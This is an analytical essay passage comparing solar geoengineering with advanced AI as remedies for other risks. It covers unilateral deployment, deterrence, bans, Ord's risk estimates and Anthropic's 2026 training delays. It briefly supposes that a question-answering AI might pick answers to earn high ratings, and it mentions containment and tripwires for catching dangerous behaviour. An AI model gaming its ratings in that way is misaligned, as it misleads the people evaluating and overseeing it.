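Suppose that deploying solar geoengineering would be a mistake, and that each of ten capable states has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If six of the ten had to agree before deployment, the chance would be about 3 in a million. Real governments read the same research and watch one another, so their mistakes would not be independent, and the difference between these two probabilities would be smaller.

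In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) considered a programme that cools the planet by 1°C by mid-century. It would need at least a hundred specialised aircraft. They judged that only ten states could manage that, and that only the United States and China could do it against strong opposition.

With two states instead of ten, the chance of a mistake in the example falls to about 10%, still slightly above the 9% at which mistaken use cancelled the benefit of a last resort in the earlier calculation. The 5% chance of error per state is only an illustration, but the example shows that even if few states are capable, each must be very unlikely to act in error.

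More countries might be able to run a smaller or cruder programme, but it could be more dangerous in other ways. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* explains that injecting aerosols in only one hemisphere would push the tropical rain belt towards the other, which could cause large losses of rainfall. To avoid this, a country would need launch sites in both hemispheres.

Parker and Irvine want many countries to be able to take over the injections, because that makes a sudden stop less likely. But this would increase the other main danger, because more countries could also start injections without permission.

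### Would other states prevent it?

Halstead argues that a programme big enough to matter would be hard to hide and open to military attack, so the country running it would need the power to defend it for years. For example, he says that if a programme would dramatically change the weather in China, India would not go ahead with it without Chinese consent because of the enormous risk of war. He considers deployment by a small state or a rich individual vanishingly unlikely.

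In an online exchange, Halstead also offered an even bet of £500 that no state would unilaterally deploy aerosol injection for more than six months in the next 30 years. His critic took the offer as rhetorical because the payout was so far away, but Halstead said he meant it and suggested a shorter period. Offering an even bet shows only that he put the chance of such deployment below 50%. He would still profit on average if the chance were 10%, which would be worrying.

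The timing of the penalties and benefits supports him. SRM360 notes that a country acting alone would suffer sanctions or military strikes at once, while the cooling would take years to arrive and would be shared with the whole world. Hartzmark and Shue are less confident, because a government that expects millions of deaths from heat or flooding may not care much about sanctions. They add that merely threatening to deploy might push other countries into a joint programme. Deterrence probably works well in normal times. It is weakest in an extreme emergency, but deployment is also least likely to be a mistake then.

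Halstead thinks the usual cost estimates are too low, perhaps by a factor of ten, which would make a lone programme less likely. Higher costs would also make a restart harder, a point he does not discuss. If the first year cost $500 billion instead of Parker and Irvine's $50 billion, a fall in output of about 20% would push the cost above 1% of what remained. Governments might gladly pay more than 1% to avoid a termination shock, but fewer of them could do it alone.

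Opponents could also respond with counter-geoengineering, the use of technology to cancel the cooling. In *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means*, Parker, Horton and Keith (2018) distinguish between adding something that warms the planet and neutralising the reflective particles. They think the possibility of counter-geoengineering might deter a country from acting alone but also make international politics less stable.

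De Bolle and Kolemen use the example of Russia, where warming reduces deaths from cold as well as bringing the gains in farmland and Arctic access that Halstead mentions. They calculate that Russia could cancel out the cooling from a moderate programme for the first few years by letting about 25% of its natural gas leak, since methane is a very powerful greenhouse gas in the short term. The countries behind the programme could respond by injecting more aerosol. Each round would increase the amount of warming held back by the injections, and therefore the size of any termination shock.

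Neutralising the particles would be worse still, because it would stop the geoengineering suddenly. Parker and Irvine's claim that no country could end a shared programme alone holds only if nobody has a practical way to neutralise the particles.

### Research, companies and bans in 2026

Nobody is cooling the planet in this way yet, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board says that no comprehensive international framework governs either research or deployment. Talks have gone slowly, and in February 2024 countries at the UN Environment Assembly could not agree even on a Swiss proposal for an expert group.

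Research on solar geoengineering is growing faster than the rules that govern it. The UN Environment Programme's brief *Solar Radiation Modification* reports that funding rose from about $35 million in 2010–2014 to more than $110 million in 2020–2024. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is contributing $75 million. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. According to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), the field remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

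Private companies are also involved. The newsletter *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (2026) reported that Stardust, a US-Israeli firm, published a voluntary code of conduct in April 2026. Such a code is a weak safeguard because the company can change it. Governments have motives besides the climate. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, finds that states and firms increasingly seem to want a strategic edge, and Kelkar (2026), in *Weather sovereignty*, writes that Washington and Beijing have begun to treat solar geoengineering as a national security matter. The US and China are the two countries that could act against strong opposition.

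Several public bodies want restrictions. Hartzmark and Shue note that Mexico announced measures in 2023 to prohibit experiments, and that in 2025 the German Environment Agency recommended an international agreement not to use the technology. In April 2026 the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment, according to the newsletter that reported Stardust's code. In May a UNEP working paper found that solar geoengineering is not currently a viable response to climate change, but called continued research under global oversight prudent. SRM360 points out that UNEP's working papers are preliminary and less definitive than its full assessments.

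A group of legal, social and natural scientists rejected that conclusion in November. They argue that precaution under international law rules out developing solar geoengineering, testing it outdoors or deploying it, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026).

Parker and Irvine suggest a middle course, in which scientists study a few tenths of a degree of cooling that they could switch off safely. This would provide some information, but it might not reveal the effects of masking 3°C of warming.

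A ban on solar geoengineering that every country obeyed would remove the danger of termination shock, but it would also rule out geoengineering as a last resort. If one powerful country broke the ban and its programme then failed, other countries might have no aircraft ready to take over, so in that respect the ban could be worse than no ban.

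## Does the same reasoning apply to AI?

The same reasoning applies only partly to AI. An AI more capable than humans might remove other dangers, much as geoengineering might prevent extreme warming. But by Ord's 2020 figures, building it would add more risk than it could remove, and it would be much harder to hold in reserve than geoengineering.

Ord does not directly compare geoengineering with AI. He suggests in endnote 92 that the strategy may have other uses, but he does not single out AI. The comparison comes partly from the structure of *The Precipice*, which covers both subjects and ends with recommendations on each, and partly from other writers. Nielsen argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that geoengineering and superintelligence are part of the same problem, which is that a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to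 improve it and to damage it. He quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who was mainly worried about nuclear weapons and control of the climate and thought nobody could ever separate useful techniques from harmful ones. A reader who commented on *The case for delaying solar geoengineering research* accepted Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis for AI and thought geoengineering might be another discovery of the same kind.

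### Asteroids that people could steer either way

The closest parallel in Ord's work is asteroid deflection. He points out in *The Precipice* that people who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it, so he suggests limiting deflection research. His example of a safer method is an imprecise one, which could knock an asteroid off a collision course but would be little use for aiming one.

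Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million over the next century. Even a perfect defence would do more harm than good if the risk of somebody using it to destroy humanity were greater than that. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord said he was surprised to learn that none of the proposed methods would work on an asteroid big enough to threaten extinction. An asteroid 10 kilometres across has a thousand times the mass of one 1 kilometre across.

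Ord was similarly cautious about supervolcanoes, which he gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Wiblin mentioned a proposal to stop an eruption by building a mountain on top of the volcano, which might make the eruption worse. Ord replied that the risk is already so low that he was not sure people should gamble with it. He would probably accept a 1 in 200 chance of making things worse. So for him, the case for a dangerous fix depends on how bad the original threat is.

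Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that the fear of asteroid weapons is overstated. An asteroid would be a poor weapon for almost any state because it would take months to arrive, everyone could see it coming, and the damage might reach the attacker. Making an asteroid hit the Earth, or even one country, is also harder than making it miss. Anyone capable of that could make cheaper weapons of mass destruction, such as contagious pathogens. Founders Pledge concedes that militaries sometimes develop weapons of doubtful use, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, and that the danger could grow if people settled other planets.

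This reply is convincing for asteroids, but much of it depends on the defender's physical advantage. AI has no such built-in protection. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks that whether people can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers add and how they test them, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Someone who stole a system could try to remove those safeguards.

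Ord's recommendations on AI are about making it safe, and they don't include developing it as a defence against other risks. *The Precipice* lists four:

- international collaboration on safety and risk management
- work on how to govern advanced AI
- research on alignment, which means making AI act in line with human values
- research on other safety measures, such as secure containment and tripwires

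Containment means confining a system so that it cannot act on the outside world. A tripwire is a check that would expose dangerous behaviour early enough for people to stop it.

None of the four restricts the kind of AI that people may build, whereas the asteroid entry restricts methods of deflection. Ord came closer to such a restriction in the interview, when he said he would be much less worried about an AI that only answered questions, provided that nobody could or would turn it into an agent, a system that acts to achieve goals. Even a question-answering system could be dangerous if it chose its answers for their consequences, such as earning a high rating. Companies now build and sell AI agents, so Ord's condition has not been met.

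### Would powerful AI remove more risk than it adds?

Ord puts the risk from AI at 10%, based on a 50% chance that people will build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. His total for all risks is 1 in 6, or about 17%, which leaves about 7% for everything except AI. The largest specific risk in that remainder is engineered pandemics, at 1 in 30.

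The following calculation uses Ord's figures but is not his. If an AI under human control would remove every other existential risk, building it would replace a 7% risk from other causes with a 20% risk of losing control of the AI. Building it would reduce total risk only if the chance of losing control were below 7%. If the AI removed only half of the other risk, that chance would have to be below about 3.6%.

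Ord defends the 20% estimate by noting that the people trying to align AI find it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. But he also told Wiblin and colleagues that an overall AI risk of 2% would not be so different from his 10%, because it would call for much the same action. Treating the two figures as similar is reasonable when deciding whether to take AI risk seriously, but not when deciding whether to build AI as a remedy. If there is a 50% chance that people build it, an overall risk of 2% implies a 4% chance of losing control if they do. An AI that removed more than about 55% of the other risk would then make humanity safer. Ord accepts that modest evidence could change an estimate this uncertain by a factor of five, which is enough to reverse the result.

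The 7% may also include risk that advanced AI would add. Ord's figures for pandemics and war cover futures with and without such AI, and AI could make those dangers worse. Nielsen expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. An obedient system could also do enormous harm if it served a dictator or a doomsday cult. If AI does make the other dangers worse, a controlled AI would remove less of the other risk than the calculation assumes.

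A single 20% risk could be better than a 7% risk every century, since the repeated risk would add up to more than 20% after a little over three centuries. Ord doubts that the present period of high risk can last more than a handful of centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or fail to survive it.

But this is not a reason to hurry. A risk of 7% a century is only about 0.7% a decade. If ten more years of safety research cut the chance of losing control from 20% to 19%, waiting would be worthwhile even if the AI would have removed all other risk at once.

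Ord's figures also assume that people respond to the dangers. He puts the total risk at about 1 in 3 if humanity mostly ignores them, but he did not say in the interview how much of that would come from AI. The calculation is therefore a rough test of one set of estimates from 2020, but it suggests that AI, like immediate geoengineering in the earlier example, is a poor remedy for ordinary levels of risk.

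Using AI as a last resort could still make sense. If some other emergency had a 50% chance of ending humanity's future, accepting a 20% risk from AI would be the better choice. People would need to have the AI ready, leave it unused until such an emergency, and recognise the emergency in time.

### Could anyone keep AI in reserve?

Warming is fairly easy to observe, because scientists can measure temperatures and usually have years to see a trend. An AI held in reserve against every other danger would need a different trigger for each, and a pandemic might leave only weeks to decide whether to start it. Tripwires would not help with this decision, since they only show when to stop an AI.

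People would also have to know how dangerous the AI was. Ord expects the arguments about this to remain uncertain, so one expert might put the risk at 2%, another at 20% and another at 50%. Those with the lowest estimates would then go ahead, under economic, social or military pressure, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. He hopes that near misses will make the danger impossible to ignore, but warns that even a clear danger may not stop people. In nuclear strategy, for example, some analysts counted mutual assured destruction as an advantage.

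The clearest difference between AI and geoengineering is that AI can't be kept unused, since more than a billion people already use it. Companies sell access to their AI systems and use those systems to help build the next ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" that makes the risks more acute. Unused aerosol aircraft have no comparable market. They are also difficult to steal in large numbers, whereas a thief who copied an AI model could run it elsewhere.

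In principle, companies could keep selling today's AI and hold back only systems that surpass humanity, which are the systems Ord's 20% refers to. But it is hard to know where to stop, because each generation of AI helps to produce the next. Even a system that is never released could increase the danger if its developer used it for research.

The number of capable actors is also a problem. Perhaps only two states could force through a large aerosol programme, but several AI companies are close to one another in capability. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one company held its best system in reserve, a competitor would probably have something similar within a year.

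### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic, a leading AI company, had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy.

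Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shows dangerous capabilities arriving a median of only 2 to 3 days later, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate doesn't measure gains in security or alignment, which were the purpose of the delay.

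Another of Anthropic's measures is closer to a last resort, because it leaves a finished technique unused, though only briefly and for one purpose. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Lifland predicts that keeping this rule throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

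Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's median estimates are that this wait would cause a delay of about two months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that restrictions on using a new model slow progress more than a short pause before training one does.

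Neither measure would reserve AI for an emergency, and Amodei does not propose to. He considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because he expects AI to bring great benefits. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if China seemed determined to race regardless. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

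Lifland's plan is closer to Ord's advice to wait until the fix is clearly the lesser danger. It also shows how hard that advice is to follow when rivals are only months behind. Amodei's approach is easier for one company to adopt, but it provides weeks or months, while Lifland thinks years are necessary.

### Is it too early for AI safety research?

In an online exchange about Halstead's post, a critic argued that his case for delaying geoengineering research would also rule out research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The critic said that AGI, like geoengineering, was some way off, and that safety research might give humanity false confidence and speed up the development of a technology that nobody could control. The critic thought early research was justified in both cases because the problems are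 complex and take a long time to solve.

Halstead called the comparison a distraction. He saw two important differences between the cases, and said that if they were alike he would favour delaying AGI safety research too. First, AGI might arrive within 20 years, which he gave as Ord's median estimate, while he expected nobody to use solar geoengineering for about 50 years. Second, he thought AGI safety research had very little downside. He had never seen anyone else object that it might make people underestimate the danger, whereas climate researchers widely avoid speaking well of solar geoengineering for fear of weakening emission cuts.

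His point about timing was already strong, and it is stronger now that forecasters measure delays to the automation of AI research in weeks. His claim about the downside is weaker, because a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Some safety research could therefore speed up development, as the critic feared.

The critic also compares the wrong kinds of research. Geoengineering research develops the dangerous fix, so its counterpart is research on AI capabilities. AI safety research is more like studying how to stop an aerosol programme without a termination shock. Halstead's argument does not carry over to capabilities research either, because it relies on nobody using the technology for decades, and companies already use AI.

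In 2020, Ord partly agreed with the case for waiting. He told Wiblin and colleagues that safety research might achieve more for the same effort once people knew what form advanced AI would take. That argument was reasonable then, but it is weak now that researchers can study the systems companies are selling and the agents they are building.
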